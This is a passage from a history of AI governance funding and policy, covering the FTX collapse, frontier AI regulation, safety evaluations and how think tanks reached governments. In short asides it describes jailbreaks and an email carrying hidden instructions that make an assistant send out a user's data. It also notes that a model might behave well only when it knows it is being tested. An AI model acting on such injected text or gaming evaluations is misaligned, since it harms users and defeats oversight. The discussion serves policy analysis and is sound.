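For most of 2022, the field seemed to have found a second very large funder. That February, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund, with AI as one of its main interests. It planned to give away at least $100 million within a year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had handled FHI's 2018 award at Open Philanthropy, so the people deciding on grants would not have been entirely new to the field.

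By September 2022 the FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million across all its causes. Its staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX went bankrupt the next day. Nobody outside the fund knows exactly how much money AI research lost. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts the fund's grants only up to August 2022 and cautions that even this total may be too high, because FTX may never have paid some of them.

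Organisations that had already received FTX money could lose it too, because a bankruptcy court can order charities to return recent gifts. Effective Ventures, the charity through which GovAI received grants at the time, agreed in 2023 to repay $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX grants, but it also paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how much stricter to be about funding. FTX's collapse thus left more applicants competing for money from the one large donor that remained. Some people responded by setting up alternatives. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counts five new grantmaking bodies launched since the start of 2023, though not all dealt with AI.

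### How much depended on one funder?

No complete funding records exist for the extreme-risk side of the field, but adding up the main awards of known size gives a rough answer. The table covers the early FLI round and grants to FHI, GovAI and the Leverhulme Centre between 2015 and 2021, with amounts converted to dollars.

| Award | Open Philanthropy ($m) | Others ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's first round, 2015 | 1.2 | 6.0 (Musk) |
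| Leverhulme Centre, 2015 | – | 15.0 (Leverhulme Trust) |
| FHI, research council grant | – | 2.2 (European Research Council) |
| FHI, 2017 | 2.0 | – |
| FHI, 2018 (amount committed by January 2021) | 12.3 | – |
| GovAI, 2020 and 2021 | 3.0 | – |
| **Total** | **18.5** | **23.2** |

Open Philanthropy supplied $18.5 million of the $41.7 million, or 44%. The Leverhulme Centre spent much of its money on other subjects, such as animal intelligence and stories about AI. If only a third of its grant counts as funding for work on extreme risks, Open Philanthropy's share rises to 58%. Adding CSET's $102 million to the original total raises the share to 84%, but most of CSET's researchers studied security and competition, so it belongs only partly to the extreme-risk side of the field.

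These figures include money for technical research and biosecurity, as well as part of a 2018 award that FHI never spent. They leave out small donors and more than 30 other grants on Muehlhauser's list. Including the donors would lower the main funder's share, while including the grants would raise it. Overall, about half the money seems to have come from that one funder, and well over half under any definition that includes CSET.

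Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $3 million in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*, and $2.8 million in June, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*. Together these grants equal 49% of the $11.9 million GovAI spent that year. Counting a further grant in May would raise that share, unless GovAI kept some of the money for later.

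EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders* attributes about 60% of outside funding for AI safety as a whole to Open Philanthropy. This is weak evidence, since the wiki's own quality score for its entry on Moskovitz is 49 out of 100. But Open Philanthropy itself said that it gave far more to AI governance than any of the other donors it advised on the subject.

An organisation that gets half its income from one funder can depend on that funder more than the share suggests. Losing that money usually forces it to dismiss staff, and other donors may take the main funder's refusal as a bad sign. Some groups could not use the main funder's money at all. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* notes that many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear to be influenced by an American organisation, and that foundations cannot pay for political campaigns.

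### New donors and AI fortunes

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* called efforts to reduce AI risks profoundly underfunded and argued that additional donors would make a more effective coalition. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving the next month, as it sought to work with more donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna.

Giving has since grown quickly. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that in 2026 Coefficient Giving was more than doubling its AI safety donations. Macroscopic, another grantmaker, was more than tripling its own, and Longview, which advises wealthy donors, appeared to have done so already. The main newcomer was the OpenAI Foundation, which was about to start large-scale giving. The other big funders had all supported the field for years, so public interest in AI had not yet brought in many large new donors.

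The stock market may change that. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 listing price. Many of its 5,300 employees may become donors too. The company used to match early employees' gifts three to one, and *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) says that about half its staff take part in donation matching. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in October.

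*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies listed their shares. If 1% of that went to AI governance, the field would have about $400 million a year, enough for more than 30 organisations the size of GovAI in 2025.

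AI governance research might get much less. The new donors also care about global health, poverty and animal welfare, and Anthropic says its public benefit fund will not pay for lobbying. The company will keep much of its safety research in-house. The collapse of FTX is also a reason to be careful about promises that depend on one industry. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) describes the effective altruism movement as still recovering from that collapse.

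More donors would not spread the risk much if they all owned shares in the same two companies. Stan points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI would then rise and fall with the value of the companies being scrutinized. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

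## Why did the field turn to regulating frontier AI between 2021 and 2023?

In 2020 Muehlhauser did not know which AI policies to favor, which was one reason Open Philanthropy funded researchers instead of campaigns. By mid-2023 some of those researchers were proposing specific legal duties for the companies building the most capable models. The technology had changed by then, and researchers had also changed how they described their work, which for years they had divided into "near-term" and "long-term".

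### The dispute over near-term and long-term work

Baum (2016) reported that many AI researchers thought worrying about superintelligence was pointless or harmful. Kate Crawford called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Some people on the other side replied that the risks they studied dwarfed those problems. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they cooperate.

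Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called the divide a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and collaborations, because these could greatly affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on privacy or bias could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term." They found that researchers who used them mixed up four separate choices: whether to study current or much more advanced systems, immediate or lasting effects, well-understood or speculative problems, and harms of every size or only extreme ones. For example, software that treats some groups unfairly is a current system, but it could make a society more unequal for generations. Neither label fits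 that problem well, so researchers may neglect it.

The labels also led people to misread one another. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether working on the problem now was important and could achieve anything.

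Others looked for common ground. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* recommended studying the next 5 to 15 years, a period close enough to predict from current trends but far enough off to influence. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. One person might support audits because a model could be biased, and another because it could deceive its developers.

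For a time, many researchers concerned with extreme risks used a version of the long-term label. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* defined their field by its motive, a concern for AI's very long-term impacts. That definition made less sense as forecasts shortened, because someone who expects a disaster within ten years can want to prevent it without being a longtermist. The collapse of FTX, whose Future Fund had promoted longtermism, probably made the word less attractive too.

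Researchers also wanted officials to take them seriously. A 2023 guide for people who speak to policymakers, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, warned that "transformative AI" was jargon and that "superintelligence" sounded like science fiction. It recommended "frontier AI" for the most advanced current models.

The dispute continued after the label was dropped. *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, was still responding to the criticism that research on future systems feeds hype and distracts from present harms. It defends looking ahead, but only as far as current knowledge of AI and society allows.

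### What changed between 2020 and 2023

The first cause was scaling. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, some early work assumed that developers would build advanced AI from first principles, by copying the brain, or through a system that improved itself. Nobody could draft rules for a system whose design was unknown. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, suggested that developers could get much more capable systems by training larger models of a familiar kind. Regulators could then identify the companies, training runs and products that rules would cover.

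In August 2021, Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model that is trained on broad data and that other developers can adapt to many tasks. They warned that every adapted version inherits the original's defects. If a bank, a school and a hospital all build on one model, its developer may be able to fix, once for all three, a flaw they would struggle to fix separately. This was an argument for regulating the developer, whether the concern was bias or catastrophe.

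European legislators faced the same problem. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted systems by their use, with strict rules for purposes such as recruitment and policing, but a general-purpose model has no single use. EU governments began adding provisions for general-purpose AI late that year, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on developers of foundation models. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) says that regulating these models became a priority after the "ChatGPT shock", but EU governments had started work on it about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

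ChatGPT's larger effect was to draw public attention to AI, and two open letters then directed that attention towards extreme risks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. None of the leading companies announced a pause. Gebru, Bender and Mitchell replied that the letter focused on imagined dangers and ignored people whom AI was already harming. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

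The letters gave officials a reason to act but few details about how. The order of events suggests that scaling gave researchers a target for regulation, and that ChatGPT and the letters drew attention to their work.

### What "frontier AI" means

People had long used "frontier" loosely for the leading edge of a technology, but it became a policy term in 2023. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) applied it to models that are about as capable as the best existing ones and differ from them in scale, design or abilities. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month, and the British government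 adopted the term for its November summit.

A model can count as frontier under one definition but not the other. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 and is far behind it now, so it no longer counts under the first. Under the second, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains a frontier model however old it is. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* also discusses a third approach, a compute threshold.

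A poorly chosen definition can undermine a law. In the 1990s, American export rules defined "high-performance computers" by a speed threshold, which officials had to change six times within a decade as ordinary machines caught up. Anderljung and colleagues considered several legal definitions of frontier AI and found none of them fully satisfactory.

### The case for regulation, premise by premise

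*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities, think tanks and a law firm, though not every author endorsed every claim. Their argument starts from three problems.

The first premise is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. The evidence includes the sudden jumps in ability that Ganguli and colleagues had also described. The premise would hold even without those jumps, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that asking a model to reason step by step could make it much better at solving problems.

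The second problem is that developers cannot reliably make a released model safe. Users find "jailbreaks", instructions that get around the model's safeguards. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends the attacker the user's private data. Even a safeguard that always worked as designed would have difficulty with requests whose harm depends on context, because an advertiser and a propagandist can use the same persuasive text.

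The third is that models spread. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA, a language model, and within a week people had posted its weights online. The next month Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Later work suggested that such imitations fall well short of the original, so this example shows that useful models spread quickly, but not that the best ones do. The best models could still spread if someone stole their weights.

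Together these problems limit what rules about use can achieve. A regulator can inspect a hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients, but a criminal using a stolen model will not register with the regulator. If nobody knows what a model can do until after its release, and nobody can recall it once it has spread, the regulator has to start with the developer before release.

Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted governments to help experts, companies and civil society write safety standards, and to require developers to report on their models and protect employees who reveal dangers. They also wanted governments to make sure developers comply, at first perhaps through voluntary certification, but eventually through an authority with power to impose fines and possibly issue licences.

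The proposed standards include risk assessments, outside testers and continued monitoring after release. The results would determine how a developer could release the model:

| Assessed risk | Example | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | No extra limits |
| None found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads research as well as a person but has no new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk groups and monitor use, perhaps for a year |
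| Severe risk from some uses | An assistant that helps invent vaccines but could also predict which viruses would evade them | Check users' identities, block some uses and monitor the rest |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably prevent | An assistant that can design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture | Do not release; secure the model and consider deleting it |

Licensing was the most controversial part. A licence to release a model would resemble the approval a new medicine needs, while a licence to develop one would be more like the special certificate American experimental aircraft need for test flights. The argument for licensing development is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company may use it internally without ever releasing it. But Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were justified only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker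 measures looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive.

### Testing models for dangerous abilities

These rules would work only if someone could tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Shevlane and colleagues, a group led from Google DeepMind that included Dafoe, Bengio and Clark, proposed two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations check whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations check whether it would tend to. Their examples of extreme harm included tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

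They listed nine abilities to look for:

- breaking into computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating them
- planning political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- making long-term plans
- building other AI systems
- knowing when it is being tested
- copying itself and paying for its own computers

As a rule of thumb, "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm when a malicious user misused it or when the model itself pursued harmful aims.

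The policy idea was to base decisions about training and release on test results. Developers would test smaller models before training a large one, repeat the tests during training, and delay or stop if the results were alarming. Regulators could set a minimum period for outside testing before release. Some work on these tests had begun. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves and acquire resources. Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

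Such tests are better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who tries 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it, but it would happen about 1,000 times in a million attempts by users. A model that recognises a test might also behave well only during the test. And if developers train models to pass, the results no longer show how the models behave in ordinary use, just as Volkswagen's emissions tests did not show what its cars emitted on the road.

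Publishing results is also risky, because it may prompt a company that is behind to cut its safety work, as in the 2013 race model.

### What the experts agreed on

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a survey on what companies trying to build AGI should do. The survey went to 92 experts in April and May 2023, and 51 replied, about half of them from those companies. They rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

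On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement and fewer than 5% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous abilities, commissioning outside audits, restricting how people use models, and red teaming. Respondents gave the lowest average score, 0.4, to the idea that companies should notify one another before releasing powerful models. Avoiding large jumps in ability averaged 0.6.

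Company employees were more supportive overall than academics, averaging 1.54 against 1.16. They seemed less keen on notifying a government before a release (0.5 against 1.5) and on pausing if they found dangerous abilities (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else). The differences on these two statements were not statistically significant, but they concern the measures that would most reduce companies' control.

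The survey measured opinion within a small community. All seven researchers worked at GovAI, and they acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they knew. The statements were also abstract. It is much easier to agree that a company should commission an audit than to agree on who chooses the auditor and what happens if the model fails.

### The first company frameworks

Two companies soon wrote versions of these ideas into their own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on those used in biological laboratories. Anthropic placed its existing models at level 2 and promised stronger security and safeguards for any model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. It also promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures.

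OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. It rated models from low to critical on cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if every score was medium or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing one whose risk remained critical. Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024.

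With the frameworks, people could compare a company's behaviour with its promises, but each company still wrote its own rules, ran most of the tests and could change the rules or the tests. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework. It also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, even though the policy was meant to resist competitive pressure.

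### Objections to licensing and to the word "frontier"

Many critics feared that licensing would protect the companies that already led the market. Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, which made the idea look suspicious. A $2 million compliance cost, for example, would add 1% to the cost of a $200 million training run but 20% to that of a $10 million one. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the danger and suggested subsidies for small developers, limits on officials taking jobs at the companies they regulate, and rules that apply only to the most expensive models. The last would help most, but the rules would have to extend to cheaper models over time if those became dangerous.

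Developers of open models objected on more basic grounds, because the proposed standards would require companies to be able to withdraw a model quickly, which is impossible once its weights are public. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, who had commented on a draft of the paper, warned in July 2023 that strict licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and governments and probably not make anyone safer. He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI and leave its development open.

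Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this objection, acknowledging that open models are often a public good because they lower costs and let academics check companies' claims. They wanted to withhold only models with potentially dangerous abilities, as security researchers withhold details of software flaws until they are fixed. The comparison is imperfect because a software company can usually fix a flaw within months. Nobody knows how long it would take to protect the public against engineered viruses, so for some models the delay could amount to a ban.

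The preference for regulating uses has support well beyond the open-source community. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argued that AI is not a single thing, and that a chatbot for children needs different rules from an algorithm that sets prices. This argument is convincing when the user is a company that a regulator can find and punish, but much less so when the user is a terrorist or a model escapes its developer's control. Regulating uses and regulating frontier models can also coexist, and *Frontier AI Regulation* described its proposals as an addition to rules on existing harms.

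Finally, some critics disliked the word "frontier". Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) pointed out that Americans had used the idea of a frontier to justify land grabs and exploitation. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for rejecting the term. Even the 2023 guide that recommended the term warned that people who used it might seem sympathetic to industry, which had adopted it. Legislators can avoid this problem by choosing another name. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes, what a law needs is a reliable way to tell which products it covers.

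### What had become law by 2026

In July 2024, *From Principles to Rules* described risk assessments and security measures as requirements that governments could impose on frontier developers. Several governments have since imposed them.

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Those whose models pose systemic risk must test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published a month earlier, explains how to comply. Signatories agree to write a safety framework much like those of 2023 and, in many cases, to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

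California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The law lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

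The laws also differ in how they keep up with the technology. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, the AI Act defines its category by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the Commission change the thresholds, while California requires only a yearly review. The think tank warns that legal definitions of a frontier model may diverge further.

Standards, reporting and whistleblower protection have each become law somewhere, but none of these laws includes licensing. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models or order them to withdraw a model, but developers do not need its permission to train or release one.

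## How did the research reach policymakers?

Several of these laws resemble proposals that researchers had published earlier, but officials may have had the same ideas themselves or heard them from companies. It is easier to show how researchers reached governments than what changed as a result.

### The channels

Testimony leaves the clearest record of research reaching policymakers. On 19 September 2023, two researchers testified before a Senate subcommittee. Murdick (2023), in *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, said that CSET's analysis had prompted many of his ideas. Jeff Alstott (2023) of RAND, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, warned that AI was making it easier to cause a pandemic. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony like Alstott's had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But committees often choose witnesses whose views they already want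 to hear.

Briefings can inform researchers as well as officials. Twenty days after the US government announced its chip controls in October 2022, the official in charge of them answered questions at a think tank, as CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) records. Researchers who attend such events learn what worries officials, and their next papers may reflect the government's thinking as much as influence it.

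A commission can give a researcher's idea official standing. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt as chairman and Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, among its members. Its final report of March 2021 recommended many measures, including tighter controls on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Schmidt urged Congress to adopt all of them, according to The Hill's *US ‘unprepared’ to defend against new AI threats, report finds*. He had reason to hope it would, because Congress had just put many proposals from a similar commission on cybersecurity into its annual defence bill. But several members of the AI commission were technology executives, so it is hard for outsiders to credit a recommendation to any one member or institute.

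Some researchers work in government on secondment, keeping a link to their employer and usually returning. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Regulation*, was seconded to Britain's Cabinet Office as a policy specialist. In the United States, a 1970 law on staff exchanges lets nonprofits pay people who work in federal offices.

Others take government jobs outright. Matheny, who had once worked at Oxford, left CSET to lead White House policy on technology and national security, then moved to RAND in July 2022, according to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). Ben Buchanan went from CSET to the National Security Council and later became the White House's special adviser on AI. Alstott had worked at the intelligence research agency IARPA and the White House before he joined RAND. Careers like these make it hard to tell whether an idea came from a think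 tank or from a government office where the same person used to work.

Researchers also draft text for legislators. By April 2023, Alstott had sent a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico article, reported that he asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he did so because the draft was not final. Congress never passed a licensing law.

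### The Horizon fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for people with technical expertise to work in Washington. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had written with Dafoe about structural risk and then helped launch CSET. While hiring there, he met many people who understood AI but had no experience of policy, which made them risky to employ. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he had few training programmes to send them to.

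Fellows begin with about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policy is made and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, which include federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for one or two years. Fellows may change hosts after the first year, for example from a think tank to Congress. In 2023 most earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot kept salaries near government levels to avoid attracting people who would leave when the fellowship ended.

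According to Lane-Rwabukwisi (2026), in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, nearly all Horizon fellows find a host, which fully supervises and directs their work. Applicants answer written questions, give references, attend interviews and do a short paid work test. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and does not send fellows to particular congressional offices.

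Open Philanthropy hosted the project at first because Zwetsloot had not yet set up a nonprofit, and it provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently, and Open Philanthropy says it took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit with launch grants from Open Philanthropy and money from other donors. It refuses donations meant to influence specific policies and, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists donors, accepts no government or corporate money. Critics told Politico that Horizon's ties to Open Philanthropy still created a conflict of interest.

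By early 2026 the programme had placed more than 80 fellows, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. In 2023 the three senators who worked most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. These placements gave fellows access to policymakers, but they don't show much influence. One of the three offices said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. A fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on the law that subsidises American chip factories, and the committee later hired the fellow permanently. Horizon says it wants its fellows to get permanent jobs like this, so such jobs are better evidence of its success than the passage of a bill would be.

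### What would count as evidence?

A convincing case that research influenced a rule would show that researchers proposed the measure before officials planned it, that the final rule contained details few others had suggested, and that officials changed their plans after reading the research. Dated drafts and internal emails would be the best sources. An official's later account is more useful if the official has no reason to flatter the researchers or play down their role.

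Specific details are better evidence of influence than common ideas, which have many possible sources. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a think tank shaped a rule, then learns that the rule requires safety tests, as the think tank had recommended. Many people wanted safety tests, so the observer puts the chance of this requirement at 90% if the think tank was influential and 80% if it wasn't. The match raises the observer's belief only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If the rule contained an unusual number that had the same 90% chance of appearing with the think tank's influence but only a 30% chance without it, the belief would rise to 75%.

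### Chip export controls

The first reason to think CSET influenced the U.S. controls on chip exports to China is that its research came before them. From 2019 to early 2021, Saif Khan published a series of papers on China's dependence on foreign chips and chipmaking machines. In April 2021 he joined the National Security Council, where Matheny and Buchanan also worked on technology. In June 2022, CSET researchers reported that nearly all the AI chips they could identify in Chinese military purchasing records were American designs. The government announced the controls that October.

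The controls only partly matched Khan's advice, because they blocked many of the finished chips he would have let China buy. Khan may have changed his mind in government, or his superiors may have wanted something stricter. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) describes Sullivan, who did not come from CSET, as an architect of the controls.

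The government had also been moving in this direction before CSET existed. In 2018, American officials began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) traces more than four years of restrictions, starting with those on sales to the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, in which each new rule closed gaps in earlier ones and covered more of the supply chain.

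CSET probably made the controls more precise, since few officials knew which machines China could not replace, and Khan had spent years finding out. The evidence that CSET caused the government to act is much weaker, because the public record shows who held which job but not what Khan or Matheny argued in meetings or whether anyone changed a decision because of them. Matheny had also left for RAND three months before the announcement.

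### The 2023 executive order

There is more evidence of RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2023, Matheny asked Congress in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In September, Alstott used the same threshold for security rules. The order, issued on 30 October, also used it for its general reporting rule.

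RAND acknowledges that it helped with the order but does not say how much. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, wrote that Matheny had admitted RAND's involvement days before Biden signed the order. He also cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. In another statement, RAND said that Matheny had no role in crafting the order, but that its researchers had provided technical analysis when policymakers asked for it. Outsiders don't have the drafts, so they have to rely on RAND's statements, a press report and the account of a senator who opposed the order.

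Cruz also claimed that the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations. A comparison of the texts suggests that this is an exaggeration:

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Report large computing clusters, secure them and check who uses them | Required reports on clusters; planned identity checks for foreign cloud customers |
| Make developers protect powerful models from theft | Made developers report their protections |
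| Assess models independently and perhaps hold back unsafe ones | Made developers share their own test results |
| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Created no general safe harbour |
| Check the identity of people who buy synthetic DNA or the machines to make it | Called for screening standards, mainly binding on buyers with federal research funds |
| Screen synthetic DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Left the length to the later standards |

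The order covered most of the same subjects but usually replaced a strict duty with a duty to report. Its threshold for clusters was higher. Matheny had suggested more than 1,000 AI chips and Alstott more than 10,000, while the order's limit of 10²⁰ operations per second equaled roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s.

The shared figure of 10²⁶ is the best sign of RAND's influence, but it is not conclusive. It was the first power of ten above the largest known training runs, so several people could have chosen it independently. Matheny and Alstott had also recently worked in the White House, and the figure may have come from discussions with former colleagues there.

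Most of the order had other origins. *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, by Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, puts its length at about 20,000 words, and Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* counts 150 requirements. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public interview, Buchanan said the order made parts of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights more concrete. The blueprint covered issues such as discrimination and privacy, so the order drew on the accountability literature as well as on work about extreme risks. Seven AI companies had also promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release. RAND probably shaped some of the provisions on advanced AI, but there is little reason to doubt that Biden would have issued an order without it.

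### Britain's taskforce, summit and institute

The British government announced its £100 million taskforce in April 2023, partly to help the country build and adopt AI. In late May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and a few days later the three executives signed the statement on extinction. On 7 June, Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. Later that month he chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly warned about a race to "God-like AI", to lead the taskforce, which became much more focused on safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute the same month.

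People from the field held important jobs in the new organisation. Jade Leung, who had helped lead GovAI in its early years and then worked at OpenAI, joined the taskforce that autumn and became the institute's chief technology officer. Politico wrote in October that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

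Leung arrived after Sunak had announced the summit, so her appointment cannot explain it. She and other specialists are more likely to have influenced how the institute tested models. Researchers may also have influenced the summit's vocabulary, since they had helped to make "frontier AI" a policy term that year. Before the summit, the government published a guide to safety practices for companies, which included testing for dangerous abilities, outside evaluation and protecting model weights. Researchers had recommended all of these, but leading companies had begun to support them too.

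Sunak also had political reasons to act. ChatGPT had made AI a public concern, and a summit gave Britain a prominent international role after it left the European Union. Sandberg, a participant, writes that world leaders now take seriously a subject long considered eccentric, but this account of changing attitudes does not show who persuaded Sunak. A record of the options Sunak's advisers gave him in May 2023, and of where those options came from, would be stronger evidence.

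### What survived in American policy

Matheny's testimony in June 2023 did not win lasting trust from the committee that heard it. That December, the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat joined other members in questioning how the new US AI Safety Institute would fund research. They complained that AI safety research often cited itself and lacked rigorous criticism, according to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*.

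A larger setback came on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The order's requirement to share test results had been the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and had urged Congress to consider more permanent laws, although passing a law takes much longer than issuing an order.

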